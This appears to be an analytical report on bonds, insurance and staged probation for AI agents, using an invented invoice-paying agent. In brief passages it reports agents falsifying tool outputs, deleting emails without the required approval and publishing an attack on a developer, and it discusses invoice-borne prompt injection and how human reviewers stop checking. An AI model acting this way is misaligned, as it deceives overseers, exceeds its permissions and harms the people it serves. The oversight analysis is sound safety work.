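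There seems to be no direct evidence yet that posting a bond makes AI providers test more, monitor more closely or delay releases. The nearest evidence is Boomhower's study of Texas oil producers, which found that blowouts and water-protection violations fell after bonds became compulsory. Part of that improvement may have come from careless firms leaving the market instead of becoming careful. A deployer benefits either way, but a provider that declines to post a bond may be short of cash rather than careless.

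The company can check whether the provider is skimping before a failure occurs. The contract could require the provider to run each update on a set of past invoices and keep the results, with forfeiture if it skips the test. If the company audited half of the updates and always spotted a missing test, q would be 0.5 for each update. If skipping one test saved the provider $2,000, only $4,000 would then have to be at risk to make skipping it unprofitable.

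## Choosing who puts up the money and how claims are settled

In a standard contract with no bond, the deployer bears most of the loss. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* limit each side's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits, lost data and other indirect losses. The customer must also decide whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it. The main exception to the cap is for claims that the service infringes someone's intellectual property, so it doesn't help a company whose agent has paid the wrong supplier.

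OpenAI's services agreement of May 2025 has a similar twelve-month cap, which doesn't apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. The January 2026 version keeps the cap, according to a machine-written summary on ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms.

These contracts cover access to a model, but companies that sell finished agents usually offer little more. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's *Moving from Generative AI to AI Agents* (2026), vendors still sell most agents on ordinary software-subscription terms. Under these terms, vendors typically promise that the service will be available, but not that it will do the job correctly.

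Suppose the provider of the invented invoice agent uses the same cap. After a full year it owes at most $25,000, enough to cover 31 bad payments. After the first month it has collected only about $2,100, which doesn't cover three. The cap is lowest when the agent is new and the company knows least about it. If the provider spends 10 cents an invoice on another company's model, it can likewise recover at most $2,500 a year from the model's developer, even if the model caused the whole loss.

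A company that negotiates a bond has to exempt it from the cap in writing. Otherwise the provider can argue that it owes no more than $25,000, however large the bond is.

### Collateral, sureties, insurance and withheld fees

The table compares the main sources of money for the invented agent at full scope, where the maximum credible loss is $400,000.

| Source | Who loses if the agent fails | Who checks the agent beforehand | Cost |
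|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's collateral | The provider | Nobody, unless the deployer does | $40,000 a year for $400,000, if capital costs 10% |
| Surety | The provider, or the surety if the provider can't repay | The surety | A fee, and often collateral as well |
| Insurance bought by the provider | The insurer, up to the policy limit | The insurer | A premium, and sometimes a fee for testing |
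| Insurance bought by the deployer | The insurer, up to the limit, after any deductible | The insurer, which also looks at the deployer's controls | A premium |
| Fees held back | The provider, up to the amount held | Nobody, unless the deployer does | About $1,250 a year if the company holds each fee until year-end |

Holding back fees costs the provider little because the money builds up gradually, and the average amount withheld is only $12,500. For the same reason, the fund is nearly empty in the first weeks, so holding back fees works better as an addition to a bond than as a replacement.

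Surety bonds on AI agents seem to have no public price. Without a track record to examine, a surety may ask a start-up for full collateral. The start-up would then pay the surety's fee on top of the cost of locking up its own cash.

Who buys the insurance affects what it covers. A provider's liability policy pays what the provider legally owes, so if the contract caps that liability at $25,000, even a $5 million policy pays the invoice company at most $25,000. If the invoice company instead insures its own losses, the payout doesn't depend on the provider's liability, but the company pays the premium and the provider has less reason to be careful.

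The invented company could combine these sources. The provider would put $50,000 of its own cash in escrow, the amount needed for deterrence. It would also buy a guarantee under which an insurer pays the company directly for losses between $50,000 and $400,000. Whether an insurer would agree depends on what it can learn about the agent.

### Guarantees that pay when accuracy falls

Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. According to Munich Re's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it first examines how the provider develops, updates and monitors a model, and then estimates the chance of underperformance from past results. A provider can insure the guarantees it gives its customers, and a deployer can insure its own losses, without anyone having to establish legal liability.

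Mosaic, an insurer based in Bermuda, offers up to €15 million of such cover together with Munich Re. The cover pays when a system misses an accuracy target set in the policy. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives the example of a fraud detector that must catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions.

Armilla, an agency that writes policies on behalf of underwriters at Lloyd's of London, sells similar guarantees. In one published case, Armilla (2025) tested a model that predicts loan defaults for credit unions, then promised to cover verified losses if the model's accuracy fell below the tested level. By 2026 it offered the same kind of cover for agents. If an agent misses an objective defined in the contract, the policy pays for whatever remedy the provider promised its customer, according to Armilla's *AI Insurance* (2026).

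These guarantees suit established systems better than new ones, because Mosaic needs historical data that compares a model's predictions with what happened. The loan model drew on more than five million past loans. An invoice agent with 300 clean payments has nothing comparable, although its provider could run it on last year's invoices and show an insurer the results.

The accuracy threshold can also leave a large loss uncovered. If the provider guarantees 99% accuracy, the agent can make 250 bad payments a year, costing $200,000, without triggering a payout. A long measurement period can have the same effect. If every payment went wrong for five days, the agent would make 500 bad payments out of 25,000, and accuracy over the year would still be 98%. A 97% guarantee measured annually would pay nothing towards the $400,000 loss, but the same guarantee measured weekly would pay, because accuracy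 that week would be zero. An accuracy guarantee for an agent should therefore use a short period or add a separate limit on total losses.

One80 Intermediaries' *AI Software Performance Warranty Sample Term Sheet* (2024) describes a warranty from Armilla that covers the buyer of a model only up to the model's annual cost. The premium is 3% to 5% of the subscription, and testing costs another $10,000 to $20,000. For the invented agent, $25,000 of cover would cost $750 to $1,250 plus the test. Customers of the same model can share one test, so ten customers would each pay $1,000 to $2,000 for it.

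The buyer has to notify the vendor and give it time to fix the problem before claiming. The warranty excludes losses from cyberattacks and adversarial attacks, from changes the vendor makes to the model after the test, and from data that is inaccurate or incomplete compared with the test data. An agent that reads suppliers' invoices will see incomplete data all the time, and its provider will probably update the model several times a year. Under this wording, a deployer would need a new test after each significant update, or the warranty might not cover the version in use.

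### Liability policies for agents

Unlike performance guarantees, which cover a measured shortfall, liability policies cover claims for harm. Armilla's *Purpose-Built AI Liability Insurance* covers claims over an agent's incorrect decisions and failures to escalate, with limits of up to $25 million in total for each insured company and $5 million for each model. In Armilla's example, a procurement agent falls below the order accuracy named in the policy and sends clients' orders to the wrong suppliers, and the insurer pays the clients' claims.

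The $5 million limit per model matters if one bad update reaches many customers. At $400,000 a customer, it covers twelve full claims, and a provider might have thousands of customers. The policy also covers claims by other people, so if the invoice company bought it, the insurer might pay suppliers who sued, but not the $800 that each bad payment costs the company.

Cowbell's policy for small and medium-sized American businesses, launched in November 2026, covers both. The insured events include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or producing inaccurate output. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports an example very close to the invented company's case, in which an agent misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments and payments for cancelled orders. Some of the money is lost when a supplier goes into liquidation.

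A deployer should still check the policy wording. Bacudo says the cover for direct transaction losses applies to manipulation, unapproved actions or failed controls. If the company has authorised the agent to pay invoices on its own, a loss caused by a misread account number may not fall into any of these categories. Cowbell also sells the policy on a "non-admitted" basis, which generally means that no state guarantee fund will pay claims if the insurer fails. Bacudo gives no limits or prices. Cowbell (2026) says its separate cyber policy for companies with revenues of $250 million to $1 billion includes cover for AI incidents and has limits of up to $10 million.

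Insurers differ in how they check an agent. Cowbell considers how a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority the tools have and what controls the business applies. Fortune (2025) reported that the start-up AIUC combines insurance with a published standard and independent audits, which test whether an agent can be made to leak data or act dangerously. These audits seem closer to what a deployer needs because they test the agent itself. Armilla says its underwriters review each system, but it also advertises cover within 24 hours, which would leave little time to test an agent on a particular company's invoices.

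### Exclusions and gaps in older policies

A company's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as unauthorised access, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account is using access the company gave it. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that most insurers are clarifying how existing wording applies to AI instead of excluding it. Some are discussing narrower exclusions for two of the losses that worry deployers most: failures of one model that affect many organisations at once, and costly decisions by agents acting as designed.

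Armilla (2026), which sells AI insurance and so has a commercial interest in the claim, says traditional insurers increasingly exclude or restrict AI risks. Insure Your Agent, a comparison site, reports that two standard exclusions for general liability policies took effect in January 2026 and "removed AI claims" from them. That probably overstates the change, since an exclusion affects a policy only if the insurer adds it. Exclusions do seem to be spreading, but a deployer has to read its own policy to know whether they apply.

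The provider's insurance may have a different gap. Many technology companies carry errors-and-omissions insurance, which covers professional mistakes. Armilla warns that this insurance often excludes liabilities a company has taken on by contract, and a performance guarantee may be one of them. The hypothetical provider could promise the company $400,000 and then discover that its policy doesn't cover the loss because it made that promise.

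The insurer Chubb advises buyers of crime insurance to check whether the policy treats AI-generated output as an "instruction." If a forged invoice leads an AI agent to order a transfer, the answer could determine whether the policy covers the loss.

### Verifiable agent insurance

Most of these arrangements settle claims slowly. Under Anthropic's terms, for example, the parties have 45 days to resolve a dispute informally before either can start arbitration. The customer may also depend on the provider for the records needed to prove a claim. Hua and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed verifiable agent insurance to address both problems. The provider funds it, so despite the name it works like a performance bond.

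1. The provider writes a promise as a rule that a program can check, such as "no payment goes to a merchant outside this list", and sets a fixed payout for a breach. It records the payout and a digital fingerprint of the rule on a blockchain, so that it can't change them later.
2. The provider deposits a reserve that covers at least one payout. The same reserve backs the promise for all its customers.
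3. As the agent works, the software logs each action, its result and any approval. After each entry it signs a fingerprint of the log so far and sends it to the customer. The log stays with the provider, but the customer can now show whether anyone has altered it.
4. A customer who believes that the agent broke the promise files a challenge and puts down a deposit. The system sets one payout aside. The customer normally has 30 days from the end of the session.
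5. The provider has three days to send the log to an independent verifier, who checks it against the fingerprints and runs the rule. If the log is missing or altered, the provider loses.
6. If the rule was broken, the customer receives the payout and gets the deposit back. If not, the provider keeps the deposit and the payout returns to the reserve.

The signed log protects the customer against both the provider and the agent, whose own account of what it did is poor evidence in a dispute about money. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into a break-in by OpenAI agents at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The agents had altered what their tools returned in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators reviewed.

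Recording a session with the prototype cost less than one cent, and the verifier took about 0.3 seconds to judge a log of 10,000 entries. The researchers tested the system with 16 challenges on a live blockchain, so it works in practice, at least on a very small scale.

The fixed payout suits the invoice company badly if it groups many invoices into one session, because each session can produce only one payout per promise. If the company treats a day's 100 invoices as one session and sets the payout at $800, it receives only $800 even if all 100 payments go wrong. A separate session for each invoice solves this and costs less than $250 a year. But the reserve is still shared and pays claims in filing order, so one bad update could empty it before the last customers file.

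### What wrong verdicts would cost

Detection rates differed widely between the three benchmarks that Hua and colleagues used, which the overall rates mentioned earlier, 63.6% and 79.8%, don't show. The researchers improved the agents' records on only two of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Runs with a violation | Caught with original records | Caught with better records | False alarms with better records |
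|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (attacks on agents) | 427 | 93% | Not changed | 16 of 194 |
| τ³-bench (customer service) | 274 | 18% | 60% | 1 of 53 |
| ClawsBench (office work) | 8 | 38% | 38% | 5 of 51 |
| All | 709 | 63.6% | 79.8% | 22 of 298 (7.4%) |

With the original records, the overall false-alarm rate was 6.7%.

The averages depend heavily on AgentDojo, which supplied most of the violations and nearly all of the early successes. Some of its promises were also unusually well matched to the attacks. One forbade the agent from sending the specific phishing link used in an attack, which a provider could hardly have known in advance. The invoice agent's ordinary mistakes are probably more like those in the customer-service runs, where the rules missed most violations until the records improved. For those runs and the office tasks, a panel of three language models labeled the violations.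 Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 51 of 60 sampled runs, so the detection rates are approximate.

Suppose the invented agent makes 125 bad payments in a year, costing $100,000 in total, and the company challenges all of them. At the overall rates, it would recover about $63,600 with the original records and $79,800 with better ones. At the original customer-service rate, it would recover about $18,000. Missed violations also weaken deterrence because they make the provider less likely to lose its money.

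False alarms could cost the provider far more, because correct payments far outnumber bad ones. If somebody challenged all 24,875 correct payments and the verifier wrongly upheld 6.7% of the challenges, the provider would pay out on about 1,670 of them. At $800 each, that would total more than $1.3 million on a $25,000 contract.

The claimant's deposit is supposed to prevent this. A customer that challenges correct payments at random wins $800 about 6.7% of the time and otherwise loses its deposit, so a $60 deposit makes random challenges unprofitable. But the errors aren't random, because the same log and rule always produce the same verdict. In one AgentDojo task, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and supplied her address. The rule flagged the email because the address was in the request but not in the structured list of permitted recipients.

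A dishonest customer could exploit a blind spot like that repeatedly. At the invoice company, a manager might approve new suppliers by email without adding them to the list, then claim $800 every time the agent correctly paid one. A larger deposit wouldn't help, since the manager would expect to win. The provider would do better to require managers to approve suppliers through a form that the software records, and to have a person review any claim where the customer has lost nothing before it is paid.

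### The agent's fault or the instruction's

Rules of this kind can't catch every failure. A program can check whether a payment went to an approved supplier and stayed below a limit, but it can't detect that the agent paid $1,900 on a $1,500 invoice unless the log also contains a reliable record of the amount due. Hua and colleagues examined nine real incidents and found one that no rule would fit, in which an agent published an article attacking a software developer who had rejected its work. Whether such an article is defamatory is a matter of judgement. The system also can't determine what a general computer command did, only that the agent ran it and whether someone approved it.

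People can also disagree about who caused a failure that everyone can see. In February 2026 an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to wait for her approval. She said the agent deleted them because it lost that instruction when it summarised a long conversation. A provider might answer that she should have restricted the agent's access to her mailbox. If the provider had promised that the software would require a recorded approval before each deletion, the deletions would have broken that promise whatever their cause, and nobody would need to settle the argument.

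The sharpest disagreements are over who pays for attacks. Suppose a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice to make the agent pay a different account. Hua and colleagues would make the provider pay, even if the customer planted the instruction, because an agent should follow its rules however someone manipulates it. Cowbell lists adversarial manipulation among its insured events, while Armilla's 2024 warranty excluded it. The same forged invoice could therefore have three different outcomes under these three contracts, and a provider that accepted the first would give its own customers a reason to attack it. It seems fairer to make the provider pay for attacks by outsiders but not for attacks by the claimant, although somebody then has to investigate who planted the instruction.

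For ordinary errors, the contract can avoid most arguments about fault by defining failure by its result. The invented company and its provider might agree that a payment is bad if the account, amount or invoice number differs from the approved purchase order. The provider would cover the loss unless the purchase order or supplier list was wrong when the agent read it. If an employee typed the wrong account number into the supplier list, the company would bear the loss. Both sides would need a dated copy of the list, which costs very little to keep.

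This definition also makes small claims quick to pay. The company could send the bank statement and the purchase order to the escrow agent, which would pay claims of up to $5,000 within ten days unless the provider produced a conflicting record. Larger claims would go to an accountant whom both sides named in the contract. Defining losses in advance also helps with insurance. Armilla's *Your AI product passed technical due diligence* advises buyers to ask whether the policy defines how to decide that a loss was "caused by AI", or leaves that decision to the insurer when someone files a claim.

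### Paying the victim or destroying the money

In blockchain systems, a forfeited stake doesn't always go to the person who suffered the loss. ERC-8183, a draft standard for hiring agents through a blockchain, contains little about bonds. Moonbeam's *The bond should pay the victim* (2026) reports that the designs under discussion destroy the forfeited money. Moonbeam, which is developing its own guarantee system but has not launched it, wants the money to go to the harmed customer, up to the proven damage.

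Its main argument is that destroying the money punishes the provider but leaves the customer with the loss. It adds that customers will avoid unknown providers if a guarantee can't repay them. This is plainly right for the invoice company.

The case for destroying forfeited money is that nobody then profits from a false claim. Hua and colleagues describe an attack that this would make unprofitable. A provider that knows how to make its own agent break a promise can pose as a customer, trigger the failure and collect the reserve before genuine customers file their claims. Because the blockchain shows that the reserve is empty, the attack works only once and ruins the provider's reputation, but a provider that was about to close anyway might not care.

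Moonbeam's limit on payments reduces the temptation for customers, since they can't gain more than they lost. But it weakens deterrence when the damage is small compared with the penalty needed. In the earlier hypothetical example, a provider needed to post a $40,000 bond to be deterred from skipping $2,000 of tests, although the failure cost the deployer only $10,000. If the provider forfeits only that $10,000, skipping the tests saves it $2,000 but raises its chance of forfeiture by five percentage points, which costs it just $500 on average.

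The deployer can keep both effects by separating the penalty from the compensation. The provider would forfeit $40,000, of which $10,000 would go to the deployer and $30,000 to a charity or a fund that neither side controls. The provider would resist losing $40,000 over an honest mistake, so the contract should reserve the larger penalty for a proven breach, such as a skipped test. For ordinary bad payments, the provider would owe only the loss.

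None of these rules matters if customers never file claims. Moonbeam quotes a participant in the discussion of the standard who counted twelve dispute-resolution requests across 96,475 registered agents. It concludes that people skip any optional check. Many of those agents may have been idle or done nothing wrong, so the figure doesn't show how many failures went unclaimed. It would still be prudent for the invoice company to automatically compare every payment with its purchase order before the provider's fee leaves escrow.

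## Setting the scope and length of probation

Few new providers could post a $400,000 bond, and an insurer has little reason to guarantee an agent with no record. The company in the invented example can instead start the agent on work that puts far less money at risk, then expand that work as evidence builds up. The company has to decide how small to start and how much evidence to require before each increase.

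### Ways to limit an agent

The table shows five limits as they would apply to the invoice agent.

| Limit | What the agent does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Observe only | Processes invoices but pays nothing | Very little, if it can't send data out |
| Draft for approval | Prepares payments for staff to release | Staff release a bad payment |
| Value cap | Pays alone, up to a set amount | Many small payments go wrong |
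| Reversible cases only | Takes only actions that staff can undo | Nobody looks until it's too late to undo them |
| Later review | Pays alone, and staff check some payments afterwards | The money has gone before anyone checks |

Most published schemes arrange limits like these in tiers. In *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), an agent starts as a silent observer, then writes isolated drafts, then writes drafts that take effect once a person approves them, and finally acts alone under monitoring. Each skill has its own tier, so an agent could pay regular suppliers on its own while still drafting payments to new ones. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes similar tiers for agents that repair Microsoft's cloud network, with a separate level of trust for each category of incident.

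A deployer can also combine limits. *AI-Augmented CI/CD Pipelines* (Baqar, Naqvi and Khanda, 2025) proposes four tiers for agents that manage software releases. In the third tier, an agent may withdraw a faulty new version without asking for approval, but only while that version handles at most 20% of traffic.

Restricting an agent to reversible actions barely limits it in some kinds of work. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of almost a million agent actions appeared irreversible, although nearly half of the actions were in software engineering and Anthropic's own model classified them. Payments are harder to undo. The invoice company can make them partly reversible by having the agent schedule each one for the following day, so that staff can cancel it. This only works if someone checks the queue before the bank releases the money.

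### Trading scope against bond and time

Suppose the bank limits the invented agent to 10 payments and $4,000 a day, an average of $400 each. The maximum credible loss falls from $400,000 to:

10 × 5 × ($400 × 0.4 + $200) = 50 × $360 = $18,000

A narrower scope can therefore substitute for a larger bond. A company that can get only an $18,000 bond can still use the agent if it keeps the possible loss within that amount. The same bond would also cover four payments a day at the usual average of $1,500, since 20 undiscovered errors would cost $16,000.

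An $18,000 bond is enough to deter carelessness during a probation of 30 working days. The $50,000 bond calculated earlier assumed that the provider could save $20,000 by skimping for a full year. Over 30 working days it would save about $2,400, so at the same 40% chance of detection a $6,000 bond would be enough. However, a provider that skips its one-off tests before release saves their full cost immediately, so the company should ask to see the test results before probation begins.

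The main drawback of a small scope is that probation takes longer. At 10 payments a day, 300 clean payments take 30 working days, and 3,000 take 300 working days, which is more than a year. The provider will probably have replaced the model by then. The table shows the trade-off for payments averaging $400.

| Payments a day | Maximum credible loss | Working days for 300 payments | Working days for 3,000 payments |
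|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $18,000 | 30 | 300 |
| 30 | $54,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 | $180,000 | 3 | 30 |

For a fixed amount of evidence, the possible loss and the waiting time multiply to a constant:

**maximum credible loss × days of probation = payments required × detection lag × cost of one bad payment**

Doubling the pace halves the wait but doubles the bond. To shorten the wait and shrink the bond together, the company has to reduce a term on the right-hand side, and the detection lag is usually the best choice. If daily bank checks cut the lag from five days to one, the same $18,000 bond covers 50 payments a day, and 3,000 payments take 60 working days instead of 300.

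The cost of capital hardly affects the choice of pace. At 10% a year, tying up $18,000 for 300 working days costs $2,160, and so does tying up $180,000 for 30. The bond has to stay in place for another five days while the last errors surface, which makes the faster option slightly more expensive. But the slower option costs far more in lost savings. Suppose staff cost the company $5 an invoice and the agent costs $1. While the agent handles 10 invoices a day, the other 90 cost the company an extra $360 a day, or $108,000 over 300 days.

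The agent saves $4 an invoice and a bad payment costs $800, so one bad payment in 200 wipes out the savings. Before promoting the agent to full scope, the company needs good evidence that its failure rate is below 0.5%. By the rule of three, that would take about 600 clean payments, since 300 only support a rate below 1%.

### Gathering evidence without paying anyone

An agent can build up a record much faster if its decisions aren't carried out. In a shadow run, the invoice agent would process all 100 daily invoices alongside staff, and the company would compare its proposed payments with the ones staff made. The agent would cover 3,000 invoices in 30 working days without a bond.

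In a shadow run, the agent never has to deal with the results of its own actions, such as a bank timeout or a supplier who returns half of a payment. The comparison also assumes that the staff's payments are correct, so if the staff and the agent both accept a forged invoice, it counts as a success.

Replaying past invoices is faster still, and the company can choose which ones to include. Baqar and colleagues recommend replaying at least 100 past incidents, which would cover difficult cases that a month of shadow running might miss. The agent has to work from the company's records as they stood at the time. If the supplier file already contains the corrected bank details, the agent's task is easier than the one staff faced. A replay also can't test the agent on a fraud that nobody had tried yet.

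With later review, the agent makes real payments at full speed and staff check a sample. *HAIF* (Bara, 2026), a framework for teams that work with AI, suggests checking 20% at first if a team has no error history. For the invoice agent, that is 20 payments a day. If one payment in 200 is bad, the sample will contain a bad one only about once every ten days. But if an update sends every payment to the wrong account, staff will see it in the first day's sample. Even if the fault affects only one payment in ten, the chance of catching it that day is 88%.

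Daily sampling therefore measures the failure rate poorly, but it is a good way to shorten the detection lag for the fault that determines the bond. The company still needs a bond for full-scope work during this period, because all 100 payments go out whether or not staff check them.

### Published promotion rules

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (Baxi, 2026) bases an agent's budget on its results in robustness tests, unlike the tier schemes above. The table compares the main published rules.

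| Scheme | Requirement for promotion | Evidence that the rule works |
|---|---|---|
| Baqar and colleagues | 85% success over 30 decisions, 90% over 50, then 95% over 100 with no policy violation | An eight-week case study that never used the last rule |
| Bara | Three, five, then eight work cycles with few errors and no critical ones | None |
| Weber and Taneja | A low and falling correction rate, plus human sign-off | None, because the pilot tested something else |
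| Baxi | A minimum score on each of three robustness tests | Mathematical argument only |
| Malik | Sustained results on five measures | Production use, with no published thresholds |

Samples as small as those used by Baqar and colleagues prove little about an agent's reliability. The next table shows how unreliable an agent could be and still have a one-in-20 chance of passing, assuming its failures are independent.

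| Rule | Failures allowed | Failure rate that still passes one time in 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% of 30 | 4 | 28% |
| 90% of 50 | 5 | 20% |
| 95% of 100 | 5 | 10% |
| No violation in 100 | 0 | 3% |

At full scope, a 3% failure rate would cost the invoice company $2,400 a day, six times what the agent saves. These thresholds are much too loose for payments, though they may suit software releases, where a team can often undo a bad decision within minutes.

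In the case study, a web application's release process moved through the first three tiers on a fixed timetable. Baqar and colleagues describe the results as "anonymized/simulated". People overrode the agent 12.6% of the time according to their table, but 14.3% according to their text. Either rate would put agreement below the 90% that the third tier requires, though the agent may have done better in the weeks that counted toward that requirement.

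Bara's rule counts time instead of decisions. In Bara's worked scenario, a cycle lasts two weeks. Over three cycles, an agent handling 10 invoices a day would process 300 and one handling 100 a day would process 3,000, but the rule treats both records as equal. Bara describes the numbers as reasoned estimates that still need calibration.

Bara's framework also limits an agent's autonomy according to how much damage an error could do. Where the consequences are high, an agent with no record may not do the work at all, and even a mature agent's output needs full review. This gives a deployer another reason to cap payments. A $400 mistake might count as a medium consequence, so the framework could allow a pilot that it would forbid for $50,000 invoices.

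Weber and Taneja's rule promotes an agent only if its correction rate is lower than it was three test windows earlier. Taken literally, this rule would never promote an agent that needed no corrections from the start, because its rate can't fall below zero. The pilot didn't expose the problem because no agent in it earned or lost a tier. Each test used 40 to 60 prompts, and one language model scored another's advice. When the topic changed, the average score fell from 0.957 to 0.930, and a different way of generating answers restored it.

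Baxi's three tests cover obeying constraints when instructions are shortened, resisting invented facts, and responding to pressure in ethical dilemmas. The lowest result determines the agent's tier, and each tier has a budget ceiling. Certification loses value over time, and random audits can end it sooner. None of the tests involves an invoice, so a deployer would have to assume that they predict bad payments. Baxi's proof that the whole economy stays at least as safe when more agents join is mistaken, because Baxi measures safety as a weighted average, which falls when an agent with below-average robustness joins.

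Malik's system is the only one of the five that has run in production at scale. It resolves more than 90% of well-understood network incidents without human help and takes unnecessary action in fewer than 5% of cases. But Malik doesn't report how many promotions or demotions took place. The system can also undo its changes automatically and limits how many devices one action can affect, so those safeguards may explain the results better than the promotion rule does. Other schemes are vaguer. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) defines four stages of autonomy but gives no numerical test for moving between them.

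Several schemes agree that demotion should be quicker than promotion. Weber and Taneja demote an agent automatically but require a person's approval to promote it, and Bara lets any team member demote one. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, would demote an agent automatically if, for example, a model upgrade worsened its results. The invoice figures support this. A one-day delay in promoting a good agent from 10 to 100 invoices a day costs the company $360, whereas a one-day delay in demoting a faulty agent can cost $80,000.

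### How people extend autonomy in practice

People often give an agent more freedom simply because they have got used to it. In Anthropic's study of its coding agent, Claude Code, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Some of this difference may arise because people who dislike the agent stop using it much earlier.

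The experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That method seems reasonable for software, since a programmer can run the code and discard it if it fails. It would work badly for payments, because interrupting the agent doesn't recover money it has already sent.

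The agent's longest stretches of uninterrupted work nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out, so it probably came from growing trust as well as better models. There is no evidence in the study that users formally tested the agent before giving it more freedom.

Some users remove the limits altogether. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. The invoice company should therefore have its bank enforce the limits, so that a busy employee can't lift them by changing a setting.

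### When reviewers stop checking

Requiring approval protects the company only if the reviewers look at what they approve. Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests. To find out how carefully people read such requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

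The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But neither fact would obviously explain why people caught fewer commands as the number of requests grew.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside the laboratory. It covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by AI agents. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. With all reviews pooled and grouped by the reviewer's experience, approval rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, and comments per review fell by 22%. The larger rise may partly reflect which reviewers stayed active longest.

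Approval of code written by people fell in the same projects, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything. But the agents may have improved, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality that could rule this out.

Inattentive reviewers make an agent's record look better than it is. If staff at the invoice company noticed only 13.6% of bad drafts, 300 drafts without a correction would support a failure rate below about 7%, rather than below 1%. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean that reviewers have stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors.

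The company could put one deliberately wrong invoice into each day's drafts and have the bank block that payment. If staff caught 27 out of 30, the company could be 95% confident that they would catch at least 76% of similar errors. It should vary the planted errors, because staff may learn to recognise repeated ones.

Asking reviewers to make fewer decisions should also help. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who receives five requests a day with one who receives 500 and is likely to approve a malicious action buried among routine ones. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. The invoice company can select these actions without relying on the agent's confidence by sending staff every large payment, new supplier and change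 of bank details.

The way an agent presents its requests may also affect how carefully people review them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for individual actions. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach. Still, the company could try giving staff one daily list with unusual payments at the top, instead of 100 separate prompts.

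*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers and having them regularly do the work without AI. It also warns against letting anyone who benefits from an approval give it. At the invoice company, that would exclude the manager whose budget depends on the agent's success.

### Easy cases and higher limits

A value cap reduces the possible loss by excluding some invoices, often the difficult ones. Suppose the invented agent gets 0.1% of simple invoices wrong and 3% of complicated ones, such as those with credit notes or foreign currency. If a tenth of invoices are complicated, it gets 0.39% of all invoices wrong. On probation it handles only simple invoices, so it has a 74% chance of making 300 payments without an error. Once the company promotes it to handle all invoices, its errors cost $312 a day instead of the $80 expected from its record.

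Baxi similarly warns that an agent with high ratings on easy tasks may fail on hard ones. The weakest-link rule is a good remedy, even if Baxi's tests don't suit invoices. The company could test each type of invoice separately and hold the agent back on any type it fails. Shadow running makes this practical because, at 10 complicated invoices a day, the agent would handle 300 of them in 30 working days without paying any.

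An agent may also perform differently once its limits rise, even if it hasn't changed. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes whether evidence is valid from whether it applies to current conditions. A thousand clean payments below $500 remain valid evidence about small payments, but they may not apply to a $50,000 invoice with several part-deliveries. Shajari tested the approach only with a simulated stockbroker, but the distinction is useful for any promotion.

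Higher limits also change how people behave. A fraudster gains more by attacking an agent that can send $50,000. A dishonest provider has a reason to behave well until the limits rise, as in Gatta and colleagues' model of theft. An honest provider might assign its best engineers to the trial and move them to another customer afterwards. The company should therefore raise limits in several steps and treat the first weeks after each increase as a new test. Changing as few limits as possible at once also makes the cause of a rise in errors easier to find.

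### A schedule for the invoice agent

This invented schedule starts with a shadow run and reaches full scope after about seven months. Each bond equals the maximum credible loss, assuming it takes five days to detect a problem.

| Stage | Scope | Bond | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Shadow | All 100 invoices a day, no payments, for 30 working days | None | At most 5 errors in 3,000 invoices, with at most 3 among the 300 complicated ones; all 50 planted forgeries rejected |
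| 2. Approval | 10 payments and $4,000 a day, each released by staff, for 20 days | $18,000 | At most 1 error in 200 drafts; no duplicates after 20 simulated bank timeouts; staff catch at least 18 of 20 planted errors |
| 3. Value cap | 25 payments and $12,500 a day to known suppliers, without approval, for 40 days | $50,000 | At most 2 bad payments in 1,000 |
| 4. Later review | 50 payments and $75,000 a day, all types, with a 20% sample checked daily, for 40 days | $200,000 | At most 4 bad payments in 2,000 |
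| 5. Full scope | 100 payments and $150,000 a day | $400,000 | None, but triggers remain in force |

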